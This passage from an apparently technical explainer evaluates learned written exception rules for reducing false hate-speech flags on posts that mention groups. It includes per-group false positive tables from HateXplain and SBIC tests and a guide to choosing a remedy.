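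2. A stronger model reads its errors and drafts rules. Within each part of the policy, exceptions come before violations, and every rule states when it does not apply.
3. The moderation model labels the posts again and cites the rules it used.
4. The program counts how many errors each rule corrected and how many correct decisions it overturned. It keeps reliable rules unchanged, deletes unused or harmful ones, and sends the rest back for rewriting.

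One learned exception covers group names in casual remarks, statements about oneself and posts that condemn bigotry, unless the post expresses hostility towards the group. A word list can't make this distinction. Moderators can also read the exception and object to it.

Badhe and Tiwari tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 500 HateXplain posts, with Gemini 4 Argon writing the rules. The table shows how many of the posts that weren't hate speech received that label.

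| Group mentioned | Posts | Policy only | Policy and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 11 | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| Black people | 23 | 60.9% | 34.8% |
| Muslims | 19 | 57.9% | 21.1% |
| White people | 9 | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Gay people | 29 | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| Arabs | 4 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Refugees | 17 | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Women | 29 | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| All | 137 | 40.9% | 16.8% |

False positives fell by more than half, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates only narrowed from 68 to 64 percentage points. The rate for Jewish people comes from 11 posts; the model mislabelled nine before and seven after. Without the three groups that had fewer than 15 posts, the gap fell from 47 to 35 points. The rules clearly reduced errors overall, but the test is too small to show much about equality between groups.

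These rates also count calling an offensive post hate speech as a false positive, which is a milder error than the one this method seems designed for. According to the program's records, individual rules corrected this error 23 times on training posts about a group, and all of those rules assign the label "offensive". A site that also deletes offensive posts would still have removed those posts. Better evidence comes from two other models, Gemma 4 26B and GLM-5.2, which used the same kind of rules without further learning. For both, the share of normal posts about a group labelled hateful or offensive was 10 to 15 points lower with the rules.

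The source of the rules also matters. With rules from Claude Opus 5.5, Flash-Lite's overall rate fell only to 26.3%, and its rate for posts about black people didn't change.

The method can also increase false positives. On a second dataset, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the policy alone missed many insinuations, so the program wrote more rules for catching hate speech. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.0%, but the false positive rate for posts about a group rose from 7.4% to 18.5% (from two to five of 27 posts). The program penalizes a set of rules only if this rate rises by more than 10 points, and a site that worries most about false positives could set this tolerance to zero. When Badhe and Tiwari did so, the rate was 14.8% and macro-F1 was slightly lower than with the policy alone.

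In one comparison on HateXplain, the stronger model drafted a plain list of rules from the errors, without checking which correct decisions the rules would overturn. The list gave the lowest false positive rate, 7.3%. But it corrected 89 wrong decisions and made 96 correct ones wrong, and F1 for hate speech fell from 72.0% to 57.7%.

### Choosing a remedy

An attribution penalty is most suitable when a site trains its own classifier and deleting the group names from its test posts removes many false positives. If deleting the names changes little, better labels or more harmless examples are likely to help more.

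The table starts from what a site has and the error it most wants to reduce.

| Available | Error that matters most | Try first | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to weights, few labelled posts | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | An instruction not to rely on stereotypes | Missed hate speech for each group |
| No access to weights, 240 to 480 labelled posts with the group recorded | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Learned written exceptions | Whether harmless posts become "normal" or only "offensive" |
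| Weights and a reliable word list | Harmless mentions flagged for most groups | An attribution penalty with SOC or occlusion | False positives on posts that name no group |
| Weights and a list of names that can replace each other | Unequal false positive rates | Weak score matching | The false negative gap, and insults that depend on the name |
| Weights and a reliable word list | Unequal rates of missed hate speech | An attribution penalty on attention or input times gradient | The false positive gap, which may grow |
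| Weights but no reliable list | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | A list built from the classifier's own errors and reviewed by hand | Groups too rare to appear among the errors |
| Fewer than about 1,700 harmless test texts per group | A gap of a few points between groups | Collecting more texts, and swapping names in the existing ones meanwhile | The margin of error, before comparing any remedies |
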